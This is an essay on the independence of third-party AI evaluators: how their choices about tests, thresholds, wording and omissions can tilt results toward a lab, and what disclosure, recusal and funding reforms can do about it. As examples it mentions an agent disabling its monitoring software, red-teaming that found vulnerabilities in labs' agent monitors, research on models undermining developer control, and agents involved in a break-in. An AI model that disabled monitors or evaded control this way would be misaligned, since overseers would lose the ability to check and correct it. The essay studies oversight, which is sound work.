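Suppose a lab gives an evaluator two weeks to test a new model that will work as a programming agent. The evaluator worries that the model might switch off the software that monitors it. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The evaluator first has to decide which risks to test, because nobody can test everything in two weeks. It could spend both weeks on the monitoring software, or save some time to test whether the model lies about its work. The results will not cover any risk the evaluator skips.

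The evaluator also has to decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. A model that fails with plain instructions may succeed with better ones, or with more attempts. If it switches off the monitor in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. An evaluator could honestly report either figure. SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks, asks labs for versions of their models without safety filters, so it can measure what a model could do if somebody got around the filters. An evaluator that tests only the filtered version will usually see a less dangerous model.

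Some results will be ambiguous, and the evaluator must decide whether to count them. Suppose the model switches off the monitor in 12 runs out of 500, but in five of those the test software had crashed, so the model may only have been trying to repair it. The failure rate is 2.4% if the evaluator counts all 12, and 1.4% (7 in 495) if it discards those five runs. If the evaluator treats anything above 2% as a warning sign, this decision determines whether the model passes. The evaluator could also have set the threshold at 1% or 3%, and may not have chosen one until it saw the results.

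Evaluators have even more freedom in how they word a result. "The model rarely disabled its monitor" and "The model repeatedly disabled its monitor" could both describe 12 runs in 500. Finally, evaluators decide what to leave out. If in one run the model wrote that nobody was watching, they could report that as an important clue or omit it as a one-off.

If three small choices each lower the reported failure rate by a fifth, together they cut it roughly in half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A critic who examined the choices one at a time might find nothing unreasonable.

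| Choice | What a tilt toward the lab could look like | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Skipping a test the model would probably fail | Other experts, if the evaluator lists what it did not test |
| How hard to draw out abilities | Stopping after a few attempts | Anyone who tries harder once the model is on sale |
| How to treat odd results | Discarding doubtful failures but keeping doubtful passes | Readers, if the evaluator gives both counts |
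| Where to set the threshold | Picking a number after seeing the results | Anyone, if the evaluator published its threshold beforehand |
| How to word the conclusion | "Rarely" where "repeatedly" is just as true | People who have seen the drafts or judged the same evidence themselves |
| What to leave out | Omitting a disturbing transcript | Only people with the same records |

Evaluators can make some of these choices easier to check, for example by publishing the threshold in advance. Wording and omissions are the hardest to check, because readers usually have only the published report.

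### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

METR's November assessment shows how much discretion a real evaluation can involve. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a lab whose models help build their successors could advance faster than outsiders can assess it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

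METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main published measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also analysed the data in other ways, which gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. One of these analyses included models from all developers and gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

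The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a rare measurement of an evaluator's discretion. An evaluator could have led with 1.4 to play down the acceleration, or with a figure well above 2 to play it up. METR published the whole range, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the method.

Readers can't do the same for the evidence Anthropic redacted. It included most of what METR found most informative, and it was often open to several interpretations. METR used its right to disclose this, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material covers some central questions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that it included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

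### Redaction is not the same as a tilt

The redactions show that Anthropic controlled what the public could see, but not that METR judged Anthropic leniently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. The amount of redaction in a report doesn't show whether the evaluator was biased.

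The two problems can affect each other, though. An evaluator that expects redactions may build its public argument on whatever it can publish, even if other evidence persuaded it more. Mowshowitz thinks this happened in November, and that METR was implying it had a stronger case for the acceleration than Anthropic let it publish. If so, the published argument would look weaker than METR's real one even though METR had not been lenient.

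A lab can also comment on a draft without redacting anything. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their review in response to Anthropic's feedback, including some to the wording. Most such changes probably correct mistakes. But a tilt would be hardest to see in the wording, so it would help if evaluators published the earlier draft too.

In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, the only time it has done so. One assessed the report as METR had received it, and the other took account of corrections Anthropic was planning. An appendix listed the differences, and METR recommended that readers use the original version.

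### Which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred

Anyone looking for a tilt has to know which answer the lab wanted. In the November case, this is surprisingly unclear.

A low estimate would have supported Anthropic's public position. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of its report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two "seems plausible". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

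METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its safety policy's line for "dramatic acceleration".

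A high estimate had advantages for Anthropic too. In September, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR's figure supported that argument. It was also evidence for investors that Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

The assessment offers some evidence about whether gratitude influenced METR. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, a gift has most effect when it is better than the recipient expected, so gratitude had a good chance of influencing METR here. METR still questioned Anthropic's description of its own progress. This counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out a small one, since METR might have written "probable" instead of "plausible" about a less generous lab.

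### What other labs and evaluators have agreed

Anthropic's terms have become less restrictive. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR's embedded staff can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. OpenAI has made separate agreements with its assessors, and two of those assessors have published their terms in some detail.

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot at OpenAI. One will cover whether training gives models a reason to undermine their developers' control, and the other will cover testing, internal use and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. If OpenAI won't formally confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits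 of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish results about such models. Some of the most serious risks may appear in internal models first, so this restriction could matter more than any redaction.

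SecureBio applies its policy to every lab it assesses. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which in each public report. It usually publishes its own report alongside the lab's, so that the lab can't quote its findings out of context.

| Arrangement | What the lab can remove, or ask the evaluator to remove | What the evaluator can tell readers |
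|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November) | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | What access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |
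| SecureBio's general policy | Confidential business information, but not to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings | Whether redactions materially affect its conclusions |

SecureBio's ban on redacting unfavourable findings is the clearest of these protections, but it may be hard to enforce. A paragraph can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and a lab that wants to remove it because it is embarrassing can say it is commercially sensitive. The duty to say whether a redaction affects the conclusions is easier to apply, because nobody has to guess the lab's motives.

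A third party could also read the unredacted text and check the lab's reasons. METR did something similar in March, when it examined five redactions in Anthropic's own public report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR thought that label appropriate overall, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It thought the label on the fifth, "public safety reasons", should also have mentioned operational security.

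Nobody outside the two organisations appears to have checked the redactions in METR's own November report in this way. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful safeguard, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the public still has to trust what the committee says.

Evaluators usually say that redactions made little difference. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the material removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four labs, included a similar statement, with exceptions noted in the text. These statements are useful evidence about what the labs removed but weaker evidence about tone, since the advisers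 in the experiments by Moore and colleagues badly underestimated how much their role had swayed them.

### The record of critical findings

Evaluators that receive free tokens and access have published plenty of criticism. METR lists two exercises in which staff spent three weeks attacking a lab's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. In both, they found several new vulnerabilities.

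METR's May review of Anthropic was also critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too crude. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

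METR has also published its investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face break-in. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents.

Apollo has criticised OpenAI while its pilot is still under way. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. An evaluator mainly afraid of losing access would probably have complained in private. But Apollo also has a reputation to protect, and a narrow assignment could leave it with a report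 that nobody finds convincing.

Evaluators had little discretion in much of this criticism. A vulnerability in a monitoring system either can be exploited or can't, and a missing survey answer is not a "no". The Hugging Face break-in was already notorious, so a gentle report on it would have been hard to defend.

METR's overall verdict in May depended more on judgement. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR was right to use what it knew, and it explained its reasoning openly, but evaluators could reasonably differ about how much a lack of public reports proves.

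### Why harsh reports do not rule out a tilt

A critical report can still be milder than it would have been without the lab's support. Suppose the evidence justifies a safety rating of 20 out of 100 and a grateful evaluator gives 30. Readers may conclude from such a low rating that the evaluator is fearless, even though it raised the rating by ten points.

The record of criticism is much stronger evidence against a large tilt than against a small one. For example, an unbiased evaluator might make a serious criticism in 60% of its reports, a slightly biased one in 50%, and a heavily biased one in 10%. If five out of eight reports contained a serious criticism, that result would be nearly 700 times as likely with the unbiased evaluator as with the heavily biased one, but only about 1.3 times as likely as with the slightly biased one.

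These percentages are invented, but METR's record is probably similar in this respect. That record makes crude capture very hard to believe, but we can learn little from it about whether METR sometimes chooses the gentler of two defensible phrases. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research are also ambiguous. Both times METR criticised part of the argument and agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator reluctant to upset Anthropic might write such reviews, and so might an impartial one that thought the risk was low.

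### How researchers could measure a tilt

No published study appears to have measured a tilt in AI evaluators' reports. The mapping of 519 evaluations traced who paid for them, but it did not compare the conclusions of lab-funded evaluators with those of other evaluators. Several tests could come closer to measuring one.

Researchers could look for results that bunch just on the safe side of a threshold, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat. Results very close to a threshold should normally fall on each side about equally often. Among 12 such results, 10 or more would land on the safe side by chance only about 2% of the time.

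Bunching just inside the threshold would not prove that the evaluator was lenient, because a lab might keep improving its safeguards until the model only just passed. Re-testing the same models would help to show which explanation was right. If the new results clustered in the same place, the models really were just inside the threshold. The method also needs many evaluations with fixed numerical thresholds, while many of the most important findings about AI risk are expressed in words.

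Another approach is to have evaluators with different supporters judge the same models. In this invented example, a higher rating is more reassuring:

| | Lab 1's model | Lab 2's model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A, which Lab 1 supports | 60 | 50 |
| Evaluator B, which Lab 2 supports | 55 | 57 |

Evaluator A puts Lab 1's model ten points ahead, while Evaluator B puts it two points behind, a difference of 12 points. A real gap in safety between the models can't explain this difference, because both evaluators would see the same gap. General strictness can't explain it either, because a stricter evaluator would rate both models lower. If each evaluator favours its own supporter by the same amount, each tilts the comparison by six points.

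This comparison would miss leniency that evaluators show toward all labs. It could also make better-informed judgement look like bias, since a lab may show more reassuring evidence to the evaluator it supports, as bond issuers may have done with the rating agencies they paid. Giving both evaluators the same records would prevent this. Few suitable pairs of evaluators exist at present. Five companies have supplied METR with tokens, and OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying different questions, so their reports will be hard to compare.

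Blind re-scoring could test an evaluator's judgement separately from the rest of its work. The evaluator would hand over the transcripts behind a finished report, and someone would remove the lab's name and mix them with transcripts from other labs. Experts with no lab support would then decide which failures were isolated and which were warning signs. Some disagreement between the experts and the evaluator would be normal. If the evaluator had a tilt, it would judge its supporters' models more leniently than the experts did, but not other models.

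A smaller tilt takes more judgements to detect. Suppose unsupported evaluators call half of all borderline failures "isolated". To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 79%, which would match the effect on Malmendier and Schmidt's students, researchers would need about 40 judgements in each group. To detect a rise to 52%, closer to the effect of meals on doctors, they would need about 10,000. Both figures assume independent judgements, so a study in which a few analysts each made many would need more. A modest experiment could therefore show whether evaluators are swayed as much as the students were, but a small tilt might go unnoticed for years.

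Experts might also recognise a model from its style, and labs would have to let more outsiders read confidential records. Re-scoring could not detect a tilt in the choice of tests, because the experts would see only the transcripts the evaluator had collected.

Researchers could also compare an evaluator's reports before and after a lab's support starts or stops. The lab's models may become safer or more dangerous over the same period, so the comparison should include labs whose support did not change. If Evaluator A became more lenient toward Lab 1 after receiving tokens from it, but not toward Lab 2, that would suggest the tokens had biased its judgement.

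METR's reviews of Anthropic show why one pair of reports is not enough to detect a tilt. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research and said the evidence was inadequate. In November, after Anthropic had given it far more access, METR reviewed that reasoning again and said the models might have crossed a warning threshold. By then Anthropic had also built new models and written a new risk report, and METR had seen much more evidence, so any change in METR's tone could have several causes. A lab could run a much cleaner test by offering extra tokens to several evaluators and choosing by lottery who received them first.

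## Whether disclosure, recusal and pooled funding remove the bias

If a small bias could go unnoticed for years, it makes sense to try to prevent it. People who propose rules for evaluators mostly suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, keeping conflicted staff off an evaluation (recusal), or changing who pays and chooses the evaluators. These remedies address different causes of bias, so one that works well against bias from fees can do nothing about bias from gifts.

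| Remedy | Gratitude for gifts | Hope of future income | Fear of losing access | Personal ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Remains, unless it deters the evaluator from accepting | Remains, with the same exception | Remains | Remain |
| Ban on contingent payment | Remains | Removes only explicit deals | Remains | Remain |
| Recusal | Removes gifts to individuals | Removes individuals' hopes of a job | Remains | Removes the known ones |
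| Voluntary pooled fund | Spreads it across the labs | Weakens it | Remains | Remain |
| Compulsory levy, with an outside body choosing evaluators | Removes it for money, but not for free tokens | Mostly removes it | Remains, unless the law also guarantees access | Remain |

Nobody has tested any of these remedies on AI evaluators. The table's conclusions are inferences from how each remedy works and from evidence in other fields, which is most extensive for disclosure.

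### What disclosure did to advisers

The best-known experiment on disclosure is *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005). It used 147 students. Some of them guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it from about three feet away for ten seconds, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Each guesser received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

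In one condition, the advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and they suggested $16.48 on average. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was high. They suggested an average of $20.16 if the guesser didn't know about this conflict of interest and $24.16 if the guesser did, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than guessers who didn't know.

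Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guesser to discount what they said. Advisers may also have felt entitled to exaggerate because the guesser had been warned. An evaluator that discloses a lab's free tokens might likewise feel freer to call a failure "isolated" in the same report.

The advisers had a more direct conflict of interest than most evaluators do, though. Their pay rose with the guesser's estimate, and evaluators' own rules already forbid this kind of contingent payment. The advisers also could not refuse the conflict.

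*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could accept or refuse a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict often refused it so that they could report having none. This is a good argument for disclosure rules, because an evaluator that would have to publish the value of a lab's grant may decide it is better off without the grant. The argument is weaker when the lab provides access to its model, because an evaluator can do its job without the lab's money but not without that access.

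Disclosure may also work better in some professions than in others. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of their duty to put clients first. Many AI evaluators see their work as a duty to the public, but they have no licence or long-established code of conduct to reinforce that duty. In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, disclosure barely reduced the gift's effect overall, though it may have discouraged the least defensible choices.

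A reader who knows about a conflict still can't tell whether to treat a safety rating of 60 as 59 or as 40. Disclosure is more useful to someone who can check the work, such as a second evaluator deciding which reports to examine again.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

The field's main rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce chairs. The forum published its standard, AEF-1, on December 4, 2025, with a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation. The standard bans contingent payment, bars the lab from "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts. Anyone who directly holds shares in the lab, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation.

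The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators appeared on September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people had signed it by then, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter asks for more than AEF-1's ban on payment for findings:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. Labs may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
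- Labs should embed several evaluators and let them explain how their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

Accenture would struggle to meet the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the lab.

The demand for secure funding is the most ambitious item on the list because it addresses an evaluator's future income, not just the terms of its current contract. But the letter doesn't specify who would provide the money. The signatories may be right to ask for it, even though many of them run or work for evaluators and would benefit.

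The letter doesn't mention free tokens or grants, but its conditions cover some cases, such as a lab closing an evaluator's free account because of a critical report, which would punish the evaluator for its findings. A lab that gave every evaluator the same number of tokens, whatever they found, would break none of the conditions. The same seems true of an unrestricted grant, as long as the lab neither owns nor governs the evaluator.

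AEF-1's ban on financial control might cover a grant so large that the evaluator couldn't survive without it. Smaller gifts would fall under the general duty to disclose conflicts. Under both documents, then, a gift is mainly a problem if it comes with conditions. But the students in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment favoured the giver even when the gift had no conditions. Apollo Research's own policy is stricter, since Apollo refuses miscellaneous grants from any organisation it evaluates.

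### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Joe Bak-Coleman published his map of the forum's connections, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. On December 3, 2026, he published a second post arguing that it is full of loopholes. He also complains that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and around a third are to its authors' own work.

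His clearest example is the AEF-1 checklist question on whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the lab or a direct competitor. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR could still correctly answer "No", because the person did not work there yet.

Bak-Coleman took this example from METR's own report, which, to METR's credit, disclosed something the checklist didn't cover. But disclosure does not change what the evaluator has to gain, and job talks create a strong incentive. To use invented figures, if the new job would pay $300,000 more a year and a harsh report made an offer ten percentage points less likely, writing that report would cost the evaluator $30,000 on average in the first year alone. It would have been safer to keep that person out of any judgement about how serious a finding was, which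 most teams could manage for a few weeks.

The word "simultaneously" also excludes past ties. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher had advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

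Former employees of a lab won't necessarily evaluate it leniently. Someone who left unhappily might be too harsh, and most people who have worked at a lab know where to look for trouble. These examples show that readers aren't told everything, which is a less serious criticism than bias.

Another objection is that AEF-1 bars control by the lab under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the role. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The concern is that an evaluator might be biased against the lab it assesses, which a policy aimed only at leniency would not address.

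He also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure evaluators feel to secure future access, and that it lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The pressure over future access is the more serious problem and is hard to fix with a checklist. An evaluator can state that it hopes to be invited back, but every evaluator could say the same, so the disclosure wouldn't help readers compare reports.

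The forum has had little time to answer the second post. One defence is already in AEF-1's title, which calls these "minimum" operating conditions, so evaluators can do more, as METR did. But a checklist full of reassuring answers may lead readers to think someone has looked for every important conflict. The forum could close the employment gap by adding "or in the past four years, or in discussions about doing so".

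### Recusal and waiting periods

Recusal removes the conflicted person from the decision, so readers don't have to work out how much to discount the report for bias. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between labs and auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes some company auditors in the United States wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client.

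A waiting period before joining a lab would make the hope of a job there less likely to bias an evaluator, because the lab could no longer reward them quickly. It would also make evaluation a less attractive career. A young researcher who might want to work at Anthropic in two years could decide not to join METR. A waiting period could also apply after someone leaves a lab. If evaluation groups had to keep former lab staff off their old employer's models for four years, they would lose the people most familiar with those models.

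Partial recusal is a compromise used in medicine. Bak-Coleman notes that when American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator could let a former OpenAI engineer explain how OpenAI's training records work, but have a colleague decide whether a failure in them is isolated. The engineer might still influence that colleague, but would have to do it openly.

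It is unclear whether recusal would remove much of the bias. If working for one side causes most of the bias, as the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest, removing the lab's friends from the team will not make much difference.

Recusal also can't resolve a conflict that the whole organisation shares. METR can recuse an analyst who is married to a lab employee, but everyone at METR works for an organisation that needs access to labs. If METR recused itself from evaluating every lab that gives it tokens, it would have few frontier labs left to evaluate.

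### Voluntary funds

Money is easier to deal with at the level of the whole organisation, by pooling it from many sources and having a third party pay the evaluator. Anthropic wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture directly.

Anthropic has pointed out the flaw in its own arrangement, which companies rarely do, and it is right that no suitable fund exists. But a lab can give up control of its money without other labs' permission. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about what users may post. The trust holds the members' contracts, and Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. Anthropic could set up a similar trust for its evaluators.

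The Oversight Board also shows the limits of funding through a trust. The original money was meant to last six years, and Meta has since added more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that the board depends entirely on Meta to keep doing so. A trust protects the board from immediate financial retaliation over a ruling, but members who want the board to survive still have reason to worry about the next payment.

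The article in Tech Policy Press proposed an industry-wide fund. Labs would pay in 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the largest companies by the article's 2025 figures. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked with one lab for too long. The labs can afford this, since Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity.

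Germany's TÜV inspection associations inspired the article. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first one in response to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, to inspect steam boilers. The precedent is encouraging, but labs have less reason than factory owners to pay for strict inspections. A factory owner whose boiler explodes loses the factory, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people unconnected to the lab.

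Money from a voluntary fund is still a gift, but it comes from several labs. Evaluators may feel less grateful to any one lab, but they could feel warmly toward the whole industry that pays for their work.

Pooling also weakens the threat of lost income without removing it. Suppose five labs each put $10 million a year into a fund that supports ten evaluators equally, so that each evaluator receives $5 million. If one evaluator publishes a harsh report on a lab and that lab stops contributing, the fund loses a fifth of its money and each evaluator loses $1 million. If the lab had paid that evaluator its $5 million directly, the evaluator could have lost all of it.

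The critic is much better off, but the other nine evaluators have also lost $1 million each over a report they didn't write. They may resent it and urge the critic to be more diplomatic next time. A fund could reduce this pressure by making labs commit for several years and keeping a reserve.

### A levy that labs cannot refuse

A law could require labs to pay a levy. This would change evaluators' feelings as well as their finances, because a compulsory payment is not a favour.

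*Key Institutional Considerations* sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. Labs would pay an evaluation fee in advance, based on how much work their models are likely to require. An independent administrator would collect the money, select the evaluators and pay them when they reached agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence and the final assessment. The administrator would not need to see the findings, and neither labs nor evaluators would help govern it. The plan is based mainly on the PCAOB, the American inspector of auditors, which companies fund through compulsory fees.

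The plan forbids payment that depends on a favourable result. It also forbids paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because that would push them to exaggerate. Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the labs nor the original evaluator could block its use. That reserve may be as important as the levy, given the apparent effect of re-checks in Gujarat.

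Compulsory fees don't guarantee independence. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their products, and those fees came with deadlines for finishing reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though FDA researchers disputed the analysis. If that finding is right, the conditions attached to the money were enough to compromise reviews, whether or not reviewers felt grateful to the companies. AI labs would probably ask for deadlines too, since a delayed release is expensive.

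A levy also wouldn't deal with the free tokens labs give evaluators unless it was designed to. The fund could buy tokens at the normal price, although this would return some of the labs' money to them. The law could instead require labs to supply whatever an evaluation needs, which would make the tokens an obligation rather than a gift. Either approach would help keep evaluators from feeling grateful to the labs, as long as they stopped accepting extra tokens for their other research.

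### Who chooses the evaluator

A pooled fund achieves little if labs can still pick lenient evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to labs. Random assignment was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's auditors more honest, but its separate effect is unknown.

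Giving the lab even a little choice over who evaluates it can restore some of the pressure to be lenient. Suppose five evaluators are qualified for a contract worth $500,000 in profit. If the lab chooses freely, an evaluator that expects to be rehired could lose the whole $500,000 by annoying it. If a lottery decides, every evaluator has a one-in-five chance whatever it wrote last time, so leniency gains it nothing. If the lab can strike one name before the draw, the evaluator it strikes has no chance and each of the others has one in four, so an evaluator that annoys the lab enough to be struck loses $125,000 in expected profit.

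*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes letting a lab object to an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Labs would presumably test those limits. Many people in the field are friends or former colleagues, so a lab that wanted to avoid a tough evaluator could often find a conflict to document.

A lottery can also pick an evaluator without the right expertise. One that is excellent at testing whether a model can write malicious software may know little about biology, and could miss a serious danger there without being biased. To match evaluators to the work, the plan would have them submit proposals. A committee would check their expertise and security, and only qualified bidders would compete or take turns.

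Limiting random assignment to qualified evaluators makes sense, but it weakens the protection when few qualify. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, the lab knows it will get one of them and can be generous to both. The audit experiment in Gujarat had hundreds of factories to assign, but there are so few frontier labs that the same evaluators and labs will keep meeting, however carefully they are assigned.

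Selection also takes time. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, and METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A committee that spent six weeks comparing bids could still be choosing an evaluator when the model was released. The fund could avoid this by assigning evaluators to a lab in advance, for a year or two. They would already know the lab's systems when a new model arrived, but they would also have time to make friends with the lab's staff, which could bias their judgement.

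### Government money and political control

Governments could replace all of the labs' money with funding from general taxation, but evaluators would then have to worry about what the government wanted. A government that hopes its country's labs will beat foreign rivals may object to a report that delays a release, and one that is angry with a particular lab may be too ready to accept a harsh report.

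The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It proposes that private auditors do the technical work while a federal body oversees them. This would limit politicians' influence over the findings, but whoever controls the clearinghouse would still accredit the auditors and decide where they go. The industry fees would also be voluntary, so a lab that disliked the results might leave the scheme.

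Salary caps are another difficulty, because a public evaluator may lose staff to labs that want to hire the same people. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests that it may be wise to protect the body that licenses evaluators from salary caps, funding restrictions and changes of government. It also describes the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee the research and review the results, independently of the sponsors. Having two funders that may want different answers is safer than having a single funder, because pleasing either one risks annoying the other.

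Funding doesn't guarantee an evaluator access to a lab, whatever its source, so access needs its own rule. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. California passed a law in September that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require any lab to use them. Compulsory audits prevent a lab from shutting out evaluators altogether, but the lab can still replace the one that wrote last year's harsh report unless somebody else makes the appointment.
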